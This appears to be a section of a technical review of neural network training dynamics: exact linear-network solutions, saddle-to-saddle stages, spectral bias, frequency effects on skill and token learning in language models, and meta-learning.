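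In another experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but after training with Muon it did this poorly. The difference disappeared when the researchers added any one of three standard components of language models (a cross-entropy loss, layer normalization, or the fully connected layers that usually follow attention), because neither optimizer then produced a network that could count in steps of −2. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about large models.

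Less is known about Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Because it treats every weight separately, it can mix modes that start out aligned, and nobody has derived a mode equation for it in these networks. In a diagonal linear network, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient behaves exactly like spectral gradient descent. Adam also failed on the unseen steps in the counting experiment. However, Gusev and colleagues still saw accuracy rise, fall and recover in a digit classifier trained with Adam, though the fall was smaller than with gradient descent. Adam probably weakens the order, but it is unclear by how much.

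This matters because developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent, the training rule that produces the order in the exact solution. It is unstable at that scale. Dragutinović and colleagues describe Adam as the long-standing default and Muon as a recent alternative, used for DeepSeek-V4 and for NanoChat, a small open model. They treat Muon's use at other companies as speculation.

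### Width and the regime of language models

Width can push a network toward either regime, depending on the parameterization. The parameterization is the rule that sets how weights and learning rates scale with the number of hidden units. Under the neural-tangent parameterization, each hidden unit changes less as the network gets wider, and in the infinite-width limit the network is lazy. The mean-field parameterization makes the initial output smaller, so the hidden units have to change substantially however many there are.

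*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) calculates the effect of a single training step in an infinitely wide mean-field network. The step adds one pattern to each hidden layer, reflecting the correlation between the inputs and the correct outputs. For a given step size, the addition is 5 times as large in the second hidden layer as in the first, and 14 times as large in the third as in the first. The paper also proves that the change improves predictions on new data only if the inputs vary more in some direction that matters to the task. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, a well-tuned method that keeps the original features does at least as well.

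Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the mean-field approach has practical advantages in deep linear networks. Wider networks perform better, and the best learning rate stays roughly the same across widths, so developers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Under the neural-tangent parameterization, the best learning rate shifts with width.

Language models are probably in the rich regime during pretraining, since researchers widely credit the success of deep networks to features that change with the data. But this is inferred from how well the models work, not measured directly during training. The exact solution also requires more than changing features. Features can change substantially without the network learning strong modes first, as in the large balanced networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that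 there is no reason to expect practical initialization to produce balanced layers.

The regime may also change between stages of training. A pretrained model already has large weights, and fine-tuning often requires only a modest change in behavior. If that change is small enough relative to the weights, fine-tuning will be close to lazy even if pretraining was rich, and the model will learn the stronger of two new modes only slightly before the weaker one, or at the same time.

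## Mathematical results for nonlinear networks

The exact solutions so far apply to networks that are linear, or linear once the gates are set. In an ordinary nonlinear network, each hidden unit does its own gating, which shifts as the weights change, so the data no longer split into fixed modes that can be solved separately. For a few small tasks, the gated theory still predicts a nonlinear network's learning curve. For most others, researchers have proved only where training slows down, how it can get from one slow point to the next, and in what sense the earlier solutions are simpler.

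### Exclusive-or

In the exclusive-or task, two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the correct output is 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Over the four possible examples, neither input correlates with the output, so $\Sigma^{yx}$ is zero. A linear network therefore can't do better than always answering zero, however many layers it has. A ReLU network can learn the task because each unit outputs zero on some examples, and the correlation between the inputs and the correct output need not be zero on the rest.

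In 2022 Saxe and colleagues solved this task with a gated linear network that has four pathways, each active on one example. Every pathway has a singular value of $\sqrt{2}/4 \approx 0.35$ and an input variance of $\kappa = 1/2$ along its direction, so its strength follows the equation for unequal variances, $\tau\,da/dt = 2a(s-\kappa a)$. The loss of the whole network is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{2}\,a(t) + a(t)^2,$$

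which falls from about 1/2 to zero in a single drop. From a starting strength of 0.001, each pathway is half learned after about 9.3τ. Saxe and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden units ten times, from small random weights. Its loss closely followed the formula, and its hidden units fell into four types.

Someone still had to guess the right gates. Jarvis and colleagues point out that a gated network can copy any ReLU network exactly if its gates follow the ReLU network's activity. But the copy is easier to understand than the original only if a few gating patterns are enough.

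### Small solutions inside large networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, take a more general approach that doesn't require anyone to find the gates. They consider a layer whose output is a sum of contributions from $H$ units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi(x;u_i)\,v_i.$$

The weights $u_i$ determine what unit $i$ responds to, and the weights $v_i$ determine what it adds to the output. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across an image) or an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text). Other layers may come before and after this one.

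Suppose that a network with one unit has trained until it can't improve any further. The gradient is then zero, but some error usually remains because one unit is not enough for the task. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero doesn't change the output, so the gradient for the first unit is still zero. The gradient for the second unit's input weights $u_2$ has its output weights $v_2$ as a factor, and the gradient for $v_2$ has the unit's activity as a factor. Both gradients are therefore zero too, provided that a unit with zero weights has no activity, as in linear and ReLU networks. This means the best one-unit solution is also a point of zero gradient in a two-unit network and, by the same argument, in a network of any width. It is typically a saddle, because the loss would fall if the extra units grew in the right direction.

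Another way to embed a small solution in a large network is to split a unit into two identical copies that divide its output weight between them. This works for any type of unit. In a ReLU network, the copies can also have input weights of different sizes, and in a linear network, the extra units can be any mixture of the existing ones. In the cases Zhang and colleagues studied, training passed near the saddles with zero, rescaled or mixed units, but not near those that only exact copies produce.

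Training slows near such a saddle, as it does at the start, because the extra units have to grow from almost nothing. This explains the plateaus, but not why the next solution should be only slightly more complex than the last. Zhang and colleagues address this with invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow can never leave. A unit whose weights are all exactly zero keeps them at zero, and two ReLU units whose weights are exactly proportional stay proportional and act as one unit. A wide network that starts on one of these sets behaves like a narrower network throughout training.

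A real network is never exactly on such a set. But if it leaves a saddle close to the set with one more effective unit, it can follow that set to the next saddle before the small deviations grow large. It then stays near that saddle until another unit becomes active. This sequence is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and it lets us define a simple solution as one that the architecture can express with few units.

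| Architecture | What increases from stage to stage | What keeps the stages apart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Rank, i.e. the number of modes | Different singular values in the data |
| Linear, convolutional | Number of distinct kernels | Different singular values in the data |
| ReLU, fully connected | Number of kinks, where the output's slope changes | Probably the data, but this is a conjecture |
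| Quadratic, where each neuron squares its input | Number of active neurons | Different starting weights |
| Linear self-attention, i.e. attention without its usual softmax step | Number of active heads | Different starting weights |

### What keeps the stages apart

The sequence requires one or a few new effective units to become active well before the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

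In a two-layer linear network, it happens because some directions grow faster than others. If the starting weights have size $\epsilon$ and the two largest singular values are $s_1$ and $s_2$, then by the time the weights along the strongest mode reach a size of about 1, the weights along the other modes have only reached about

$$\epsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

For the four items and seven properties, $s_2/s_1$ is 0.65. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the other weights are then roughly 0.09, so the network is close to having a single mode. If the ratio were 0.95, they would be about 0.7 and the stages would overlap. All the hidden neurons take part in each stage, but their weights point along the same few directions.

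In quadratic networks and linear attention, by contrast, weights near zero grow roughly like $dv/dt = v^2$, so a larger unit also has a faster *percentage* growth rate. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the smaller one is only at 0.083 when the larger one reaches 1. Under exponential growth at a common rate, it would be at 0.9. One unit therefore grows large while the others remain close to zero, and the random starting weights determine which one.

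Zhang and colleagues tested these explanations in simulations with three modes. When they made all the singular values equal, the linear network learned the three modes together, with no plateaus after the initial one. In linear attention, the plateaus became shorter but didn't disappear. Adding more heads also shortened them, because with more random starting values the largest ones are closer together. Adding neurons to the linear network had little effect. A plateau in a loss curve is therefore not always evidence that one pattern in the data is stronger than another, since in linear attention it may exist only because one head started slightly larger.

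Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the data separate the stages in ReLU networks, as in linear ones, because a ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active. They trained linear and ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, and in both types of network the second plateau was longer for 3 and 5 than for 0 and 1. In the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau is 1.38 for 3 and 5, the harder pair, and 3.90 for 0 and 1.

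Stages also blur or vanish when a network starts far from all the sets of weights that make it effectively narrow, as it does with large random weights. Small weights are not necessary, however. In simulations, a linear network also learned in stages when it started with large weights of low rank, which put it close to one of these sets.

For some networks, such as those with tanh units, the theory predicts training only through the first drop in the loss. A tanh unit, which squashes its total input to between −1 and 1, is almost linear near zero, so at first a tanh network develops weights of rank one. But doubling a tanh unit's input weights doesn't double its output, so units with proportional weights don't continue to behave like a single unit.

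The results about embedded solutions and invariant manifolds are theorems that hold for deep networks and any training data. The claim that training moves from one saddle to the next is less certain. Zhang and colleagues write that the full sequence has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, in the limit of tiny starting weights. Their own analysis of the dynamics covers two-layer linear and quadratic networks and is partly heuristic. They saw the same stages in simulations of small deep networks, including ones with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer and are standard in transformers.

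### Transformers that gain rank gradually

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, had already derived stages for a nonlinear network with attention, at a time when most such results concerned linear networks. An attention head multiplies two pairs of weight matrices. One product determines which positions in the input affect which others, and the other determines what information moves between them. If the matrices are diagonal, each entry of these products is simply one weight times another, $u_iv_i$. Under gradient flow,

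$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = v_i\,g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = u_i\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ measures how much the loss would fall if that entry increased. These are the equations for the two weights of a linear mode, except that $s - cd$ has become $g_i$, which depends on the whole nonlinear network.

While all the weights are tiny, $g_i$ is nearly constant and each entry grows exponentially. If the weights start at size $\alpha$, entry $i$ becomes large after a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$, so the entry with the largest $|g_i|$ becomes large first. It then settles quickly, which changes $g$ for all the others, and there is another wait before the next entry becomes large. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that at most one new entry becomes active in each stage, so the rank of one product in one head rises by at most one.

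The theorem requires diagonal matrices, tiny starting weights and smooth nonlinearities, which rules out ReLUs. It also assumes that only the attention weights are trained, that no two entries become active at once, and that each intermediate solution is stable against small disturbances. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the stability conditions in a toy model but didn't prove them. They note that the theorem doesn't cover losses that keep falling as the weights grow without limit, which can happen with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

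They then trained ordinary vision transformers and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with Adam and cross-entropy. The *change* in the attention weights since the start of training had low rank, and this rank rose gradually. The rise agrees with the theorem, but the experiments don't show the discrete stages that the theorem predicts. They also don't show what each increase in rank does, or for how many examples.

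Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved a case in which the structure shared across tasks is easier to see. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Each prompt contains pairs $(x, Wx)$ and a new $x$, and the model has to apply the same matrix $W$ to the new $x$. The model trains on many tasks, each with its own random $W$. The entries of $W$ average to zero across tasks, so no fixed answer helps on all of them. The tasks share the distribution of the inputs and the procedure of inferring $W$ from the examples.

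The model is a single attention head without a softmax step. If the inputs have variance $s_\alpha$ along direction $\alpha$, the model's strength in that direction follows the familiar S-shaped curve:

$$\tau_\alpha\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = 2a_\alpha\left(1 - \frac{a_\alpha}{a_\alpha^\infty}\right), \qquad \tau_\alpha \propto \frac{1}{s_\alpha^2}.$$

Here $a_\alpha^\infty$ is the final strength. Doubling a direction's variance makes its strength grow four times as fast, because the variance multiplies the growth rate twice, once through the examples in the prompt and once through the new input. The model therefore learns the shared procedure one input direction at a time, starting with the directions that vary most. Unlike the stages in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, these stages don't come from the model using more heads, because a single head can represent the complete solution.

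The solution requires every task's matrix to have the same special directions as the inputs. It also requires starting weights that line up with these directions, long prompts and a small learning rate. Mainali and Teixeira present the extension to transformers with softmax as a hypothesis.

### Proofs for ReLU networks

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how a deep ReLU network with small weights leaves the saddle at zero at the beginning of training. They prove that along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. This factor is 2 in the sixteenth layer and 1 in the first, where it imposes no constraint. The deeper layers are thus biased toward low rank from the start. Bantzis and colleagues suggest that the network then visits a series of saddles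 of increasing rank, but their theorem covers only the first escape.

Analyzing a ReLU network through the end of training is difficult even when the correct answer is a linear function of the inputs. Two ReLU units can represent such a function exactly, since $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. But the loss has saddles so flat that the curvature shows no downhill direction, and it was unclear why gradient descent doesn't get stuck there. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) proved that gradient descent reaches the best solution in a network with one hidden layer when both layers train together on Gaussian inputs. The starting weights are random and only moderately small, which is more realistic than the limit of vanishing weights.

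The proof divides training into three phases. The hidden units first turn toward the correct direction, then the weights in both layers grow while staying aligned, and finally the units converge quickly on the exact answer. The early phases resemble the alignment and growth of a single mode in a linear network. But the task contains only one direction to learn, so the proof can't show which of several patterns a ReLU network would learn first.

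### Simple is not the same as shared

According to several of these results, networks learn simple solutions before complex ones, which is different from learning shared structure first. Zhang and colleagues define simplicity by the number of units a solution needs. Sharing is the number of examples or tasks a pattern applies to, and it doesn't appear in any of the theorems about stages.

The two often coincide because training reduces the average error, which favors widespread patterns over equally large rare ones, and because a network with one effective unit can do little to treat examples differently. In the theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, each $g_i$ is also an average over the training data. In the four-item dataset, the best rank-one solution is the living-thing mode, which covers every item. Zhang and colleagues describe a clearer case from earlier work on linear networks with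 bias terms (adjustable constants added to the hidden units). Under some conditions, at the first saddle such a network visits, it outputs the average of all the correct answers for every input.

Another example from Saxe and colleagues shows how this can happen across contexts. A network receives two random numbers between −1 and 1 and must output the first in one context and the second in the other. A pathway that is always active has a singular value of $\sqrt{2}/6 \approx 0.24$, while one active in only one context has a singular value of $1/6 \approx 0.17$. The common pathway grows faster, and its output moves toward the average of the two numbers. Reaching that average would remove half of the squared error, and only the context-specific pathways can remove the rest.

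But a pattern can be simple without being shared. The mode for a rose whose petals are coded as 10 needs no more units than the living-thing mode, because rank depends on the number of patterns, not on how many examples each one covers.

A pattern can also be shared without being simple. One rule covers every example of exclusive-or, yet the ReLU network needed four types of hidden unit to follow it. The same could be true of a tendency that helps on many tasks, such as gathering resources. If that means saving money in one task and reserving computing time in another, a network might need separate units for each. The theorems would then give no reason to expect the network to learn the tendency before it learns a response to a single unusual prompt.

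In a modified exclusive-or task by Jarvis and colleagues, a network can even fail to learn a solution that is both simpler and more widely shared. They added a third input, equal to $\Delta$ when the correct output is 1 and $-\Delta$ when it is −1, so this input alone determines the correct output. A gated network can use it with two pathways, each active on the two examples with the same correct output. Within each pair, the original two inputs cancel and the third adds up, which gives a singular value of $\Delta/2$. With four pathways, each active on one example, nothing cancels, and the singular value is $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$.

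These two values are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, the crossover that Jarvis and colleagues report. In their simulations, an ordinary ReLU network followed whichever gated network learned faster. At $\Delta = 1$, the shared pathways learn faster, with a singular value of 0.50 against 0.43 for the separate pathways. At $\Delta = 0.5$, the separate pathways learn faster, with 0.38 against 0.25, so the ReLU network learns a separate response to each example even though two shared pathways would have fitted the data equally well.

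## Experiments on what nonlinear networks learn first

Researchers have studied what nonlinear networks learn first by comparing strong modes with weak ones, slowly varying functions with rapidly varying ones, or common examples or skills with rare ones. These comparisons are easy to confuse because a mode's strength depends partly on how common the examples are. In a linear network with one-hot inputs, an input that makes up a fraction $p$ of the examples and requires a response of size $m$ produces a mode with singular value $pm$. This value doesn't depend on how quickly the correct answer varies between similar inputs.

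### Strong modes before weak ones

Saxe and colleagues' 2013 tanh simulation is still one of the most direct tests. They followed seven of the dataset's 32 modes, including at least one from every level of the family tree. Each property had a 10% chance of changing on each branch. By the eigenvalue rule for trees, the strongest mode is then about 4.3 times as strong as the weakest, so the network should half-learn the strongest in roughly a quarter of the time it takes to half-learn the weakest.

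To measure mode strengths in a nonlinear network, they computed the correlation matrix between the inputs and the network's own outputs at each stage of training, then calculated how much of each of the data's modes the matrix contained. The curves followed the linear prediction reasonably well, with some delay from competition between modes and from the flattening of the tanh function. This was an easy test, though, because the predicted curves started from a mode strength of one millionth, where tanh units are almost linear.

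Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, made the same kind of measurement on networks that had to learn a small random matrix. In a two-layer linear network, a mode with a singular value 50 times smaller took about 9 times as long to learn. This is well below the factor of nearly 50 given by the half-learning formula for tiny weights, because the starting weights weren't tiny. With 10 hidden units and weights with a standard deviation of about 0.1, each mode's vectors start with a squared length $g$ of roughly 0.08, so very weak modes close their gaps at the lazy rate. For singular values of 2.5 and 0.05, the equation for random starting weights predicts that the weaker mode takes about 9 times as long to reach 80% of full strength.

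Rabinowitz found similar results in nonlinear networks. Training the linear network with Adam didn't change the order either.

The closest test on real text uses word2vec, an older method that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) solves the training equations for a simplified version, using only the statistics of the text and the training settings. From small starting weights, the simplified model learns one direction at a time, and each step increases the rank. Ordinary word2vec followed a very similar course. The paper also finds that, on Wikipedia, each of the top directions corresponds to a recognizable topic. But word2vec is already close to a two-layer linear network, because it scores a pair of words by multiplying their two lists together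 and most of its nonlinearity is in the loss.

Changing the loss can stop a network from learning its modes one after another. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that a simple next-word model learns all its modes at the same time under a weighted squared error, whereas *Closed-Form Training Dynamics* concerns an unweighted fit.

In the most recent test on images, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a classifier that could identify a digit by its shape or by a bright pixel. They assumed that the strength of each cue would grow like a singular value in a linear network, and that when the cues conflicted, the classifier would rely on each in proportion to its strength. From these assumptions they predicted curves for how often the classifier would follow each cue under gradient descent and under Muon. The measured curves had similar shapes, but the agreement is only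 qualitative, because the researchers chose the strengths to illustrate the theory and didn't calculate them from the images.

### Slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 evenly spaced points. The waves ranged from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network matched the low-frequency waves first, a tendency known as spectral bias, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

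The ten waves differ in how similar their values are at neighboring points. The slowest wave has 40 points per cycle, so neighbors usually have similar values, while the fastest has only 4. Mode strength can't explain the experiment's result. A linear network with a separate input for each of the 200 points and a single output has only one mode, because its input-output correlation matrix has a single row, so it would learn all ten waves in proportion. The number of examples can't explain the result either, since every wave runs through all 200 points.

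A ReLU network needs larger weights to change its output quickly as its input changes. Rahaman and colleagues saw the weight matrices grow as the network fitted the faster waves. They also found that random changes to the trained weights damaged the faster waves more than the slower ones.

Ronen, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, approximated the training of very large networks by a linear system. Each wave of frequency $k$ then has its own rate $\lambda_k$, and its remaining error shrinks as

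$$e_k(t) = e_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}.$$

The amplitude affects the size of the error but not the time needed to remove 90% of it, which fits the sine-wave experiment. For waves in one dimension, the learning time grows as the square of the frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles takes 100 times as long as one with 5. The deep networks that Rabinowitz trained with Adam also learned lower frequencies first, but a wave with 5 cycles took 6.4 times as long as a wave with 1, rather than the 25 times that the square rule predicts.

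This approximation describes the lazy regime, in which differences between singular values hardly affect the order of learning. A network can therefore have a spectral bias without learning strong modes first, so evidence for either is not evidence for the other.

Spectral bias also affects how networks respond to noise. Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the labels in a task with two classes of handwritten digits. Slow waves greatly reduced the network's best performance on new digits, while fast waves had little effect. In a related run, the network fitted the true labels by about the 200th training step and learned the fast noise later, so stopping early would have avoided most of the damage.

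The bias depends on the architecture and the inputs. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the fixed nonlinear functions with adjustable curves on the connections. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which these networks captured rapid oscillations within a few training steps, unlike standard networks. Their rates $\lambda_k$ vary less with frequency. But according to *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the bias returns when successive inputs are correlated, as they usually are in time series.

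### Common skills before rare ones

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of frequency with a puzzle that no linear network can solve. Each example contains 32 random bits and a label for one of five skills. Each skill is to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is even or odd. The skills make up about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5% of the examples.

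They modeled the strength $a_k$ of each skill with the equation

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = 2\eta\,p_k\,\mathcal{B}^2\,a_k(S-a_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_k$ is the skill's frequency and $S$ is the size of the correct answer. The constant $\mathcal{B}^2$ allows for the time a real network needs to discover which bits matter. They set it to 1/22 by fitting a network that learned only one skill. Without further fitting, the equation predicted when a two-layer nonlinear network would acquire each of the five skills. If they all start at the same strength, the rarest takes about 13 times as long as the most common. The approach also worked for the timing of skills in a transformer.

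Apart from the constants that set the speed, this is the linear mode equation for inputs with unequal variances, with $s = p_kS$ and $\kappa = p_k$. The match is impressive because the skills are nonlinear. But Nam and colleagues defined the skills in advance, just as Saxe and colleagues supplied the gates for exclusive-or. The skills also have nothing in common, so the experiment shows that the network learns frequent skills before rare ones, but not that it learns structure shared across tasks before task-specific structure.

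In the linear theory, presenting the same input twice as often halves the learning time, if we ignore the small effect of the starting strength. Spreading a property over twice as many different inputs shortens the learning time by only about 29%.

Under the equation, a skill 13 times rarer would still be learned as fast if its correct answer were 13 times as large, or if its errors counted 13 times as much in the loss.

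### Common words and facts in language models

Language models generally learn common words before rare ones. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on individual tokens in context over the course of training, and took the center of each curve as the token's learning time. The models learned common tokens much earlier on average than rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context earlier than those that needed a long one.

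Each token usually had a similar learning time across random seeds, which suggests that the data matter more than chance. But rare tokens in ordinary text may also be harder to predict, so comparing them with common tokens doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

Wang and colleagues partly separated the two by training a model on arithmetic problems of ten different lengths. Every length was equally common in training, but the model learned the short problems first and the long ones last. The frequency of each length therefore can't be the whole explanation. The frequency of individual problems could still explain the order, because there are fewer possible short problems, so each one probably came up more often.

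*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) provides a cleaner control. Word-sequence counts predicted when Pythia models, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints, would acquire particular facts. In a separate randomized experiment on artificial languages, placing otherwise matched evidence in a deeper construction delayed learning by a factor of 1.75 to 2.86, with delays in all three model designs and both languages. When a model learns a fact therefore depends on how the data present it as well as how often.

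Checkpoints also show that models can forget facts they have learned. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often a fact's subject and answer appeared together in the training text, and tested recall every 20,000 steps. Models recalled frequent facts better overall. Yet among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval, they forgot more than they learned, for a net change of −5.2%, compared with +8% for facts that appeared 1 to 10 times. One possible reason is that the frequent facts not yet learned were unusually hard, but these figures can't establish that.

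Individual examples can be even more erratic. *LensLapse* (2026) follows the predictions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the smallest standard one, through 38 checkpoints. "Tokyo" first became the top answer to one prompt at step 8,000, but it held that position at only 10 checkpoints. A simple code completion was already correct at step 1,000, although Wang and colleagues found that code had the latest average learning time of any type of text. One prompt can't represent a whole category, and a familiar line of code may be easier to learn than an obscure sentence.

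*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that models may infer an answer from related facts or make an educated guess. So if a model answers correctly after three direct mentions of a fact, that doesn't prove three mentions were enough to learn it.

The optimizer affects how quickly a network learns rare words. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Small and grouped its target words by frequency, with about 10% of the data in each group. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

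They explain the difference with a simplified problem in which the error remaining for class $k$ after $t$ steps of gradient descent is proportional to $(1-\alpha p_k)^t$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $p_k$ is the class's frequency. Even if the step size is large enough to learn the most common class in one step, a class 1,000 times rarer loses 0.1% of its remaining error per step and needs about 700 steps to halve it. The sign-only version of Adam removes the factor $p_k$. Giving errors on rare words more weight can also help gradient descent, for the reason given by the skill equation.

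Kunstner and colleagues then reproduced the effect with images. They combined the ten digit classes, each with about 5,000 examples, with roughly 10,000 new classes of five examples each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half the data, but Adam learned both halves. In a one-layer model, the gap disappeared when the examples' inputs didn't overlap, much as in the one-layer linear network. Whether rare classes are slow to learn therefore depends partly on how the inputs overlap and how many layers the network has.

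### Simple statistics before complex ones

Other experiments examine which features of the data a network uses. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training itself, summarizes the central results. In 2023, Refinetti and colleagues found that networks first use differences between the averages of the classes, then how pairs of input features vary together, and only later more complex relationships. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues tested this idea on real data by giving networks artificial examples that matched the real ones only in their simpler statistics. The loss on these examples first fell and then rose, as the networks came to depend on details that the artificial examples lacked.

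The equivalent statistics for text are the frequencies of $n$-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words. A model that uses only 1-grams always predicts common words, one that uses 2-grams also uses the previous word, and so on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that Belrose and colleagues showed that $n$-gram frequencies correspond mathematically to averages and higher-order statistics of the vectors that represent words.

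Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested about 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two other architectures. In all of them, predictions first became most similar to 1-gram probabilities, then to 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. Near the peak in similarity to 1-gram probabilities, a formula based on word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Later in training, the formula still explained at least half of the variation.

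These are correlations, so a model could match 3-gram probabilities without computing them. But they show that the sequence doesn't depend on one architecture, although the tests of the two alternatives to transformers used only small models and short training runs.

Linear theory can account for the first step, from word frequencies to 2-grams. Suppose a two-layer linear network receives the previous word and predicts the next. Its input-output correlation matrix is the table of 2-gram frequencies. If the next word didn't depend on the previous one, this table would have a single mode, given by word frequencies. The dependence between words in real text adds other modes. When these are weaker, the network learns word frequencies first. But the theory can't explain the full progression to longer sequences, because a linear network can only add up the effects of several previous words, while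 the meaning of a phrase often depends on how its words combine.

A network that uses short contexts first can still learn broad categories before narrow ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on artificial grammars with categories inside larger categories. Early in training, the models applied broad categories to sequences they had never seen, rather than first learning the small categories and then combining them. This resembles progressive differentiation in the linear network, though the experiment measured the probabilities the models assigned to sequences, not singular values.

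*Position* also suggests a simpler explanation, that networks may learn whatever occurs disproportionately often, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to change the training data and hold everything else fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers rarely do this at realistic scales because of the cost.

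### How many experiments measured modes

Most of these results agree with the linear theory about what networks learn first, but few of the experiments calculated singular values and measured how much of each mode the network had learned.

| Experiment | What it compared with learning | Connection to the linear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network, Saxe and colleagues | Singular values of the training data | Direct |
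| Small random matrices, Rabinowitz | Singular values of the target matrix | Direct |
| Word2vec, *Closed-Form Training Dynamics* | Modes calculated from text statistics | Direct for the simplified model, close for word2vec |
| Five skills, Nam and colleagues | Frequency of each skill | Same equation, with skills in place of modes |
| Digit and pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues | Assumed strength of each cue | Similar curves |
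| Sine waves, Rahaman and colleagues | Cycles per interval | Different mechanism |
| Token learning times, Wang and colleagues | Token frequency and context length | Similar outcome |
| N-grams, Michaelov and colleagues | Length of word sequences | Partly similar outcome |

Only three of the eight experiments are direct tests, and none of those used a large transformer. In principle, researchers could test a language model directly by calculating the modes of a 2-gram table and measuring how strongly each one appears in the model's predictions at successive checkpoints. This would test the order of learning for the part of language that a linear network can represent, but not for longer-range patterns.

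### Networks trained to learn

The networks above learned by changing their weights. A trained network can also learn from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, and this kind of learning need not follow the same order. Rabinowitz trained recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, on millions of small regression problems, each with a new random matrix and 20 examples. Rabinowitz then fixed the weights and measured how much of each mode the network had inferred after each example.

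A mode 50 times weaker took only 1.05 times as long to learn, compared with about 9 times for the ordinary network. A sine wave with 5 cycles took 1.5 times as long as one with 1 cycle, compared with 6.4 times for the ordinary network. Optimal statistical inference gives a similar pattern when the kinds of problem to expect are known in advance. The same recurrent network showed the usual order when Rabinowitz trained its weights on a single problem, so the architecture wasn't responsible.

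The exception has limits, since the networks failed to learn the full strength of modes much stronger than those in their earlier problems. While still learning how to learn, they handled weak modes better than strong ones, but slow waves better than fast ones. So a network can acquire a learning procedure in a different order from the one in which that procedure later learns structure.

In Rabinowitz's last experiment, a network learned from rewards to choose among five actions in each of five contexts, and each context had a different correct action. All the contexts were equally common and offered the same rewards, yet the context that an ordinary network happened to learn last took about 400 times as long as the one it learned first. The ratio was only about 2 with a separate network for each context, and 4.3 with a recurrent network trained on many such problems. The long delay arose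 because, once the ordinary network had learned to favor the correct action in one context, it also chose that action more in the others, and so gathered less evidence about which actions worked there.

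## Mathematical models of reward across many tasks

Mode strength can't explain the 400-fold gap between contexts in Rabinowitz's experiment with rewards. A network that learns from reward produces its own training data, which changes the equations that describe its learning.

Suppose that a network makes a single choice and picks the right action with probability $u$. One adjustable number $z$ determines this probability, with $u = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training can either supply the correct answer, with the cross-entropy loss, or only pay a reward of 1 for the right action, with a policy gradient:

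$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 1-u \ \text{ (correct answer)}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = u(1-u) \ \text{ (reward)}.$$

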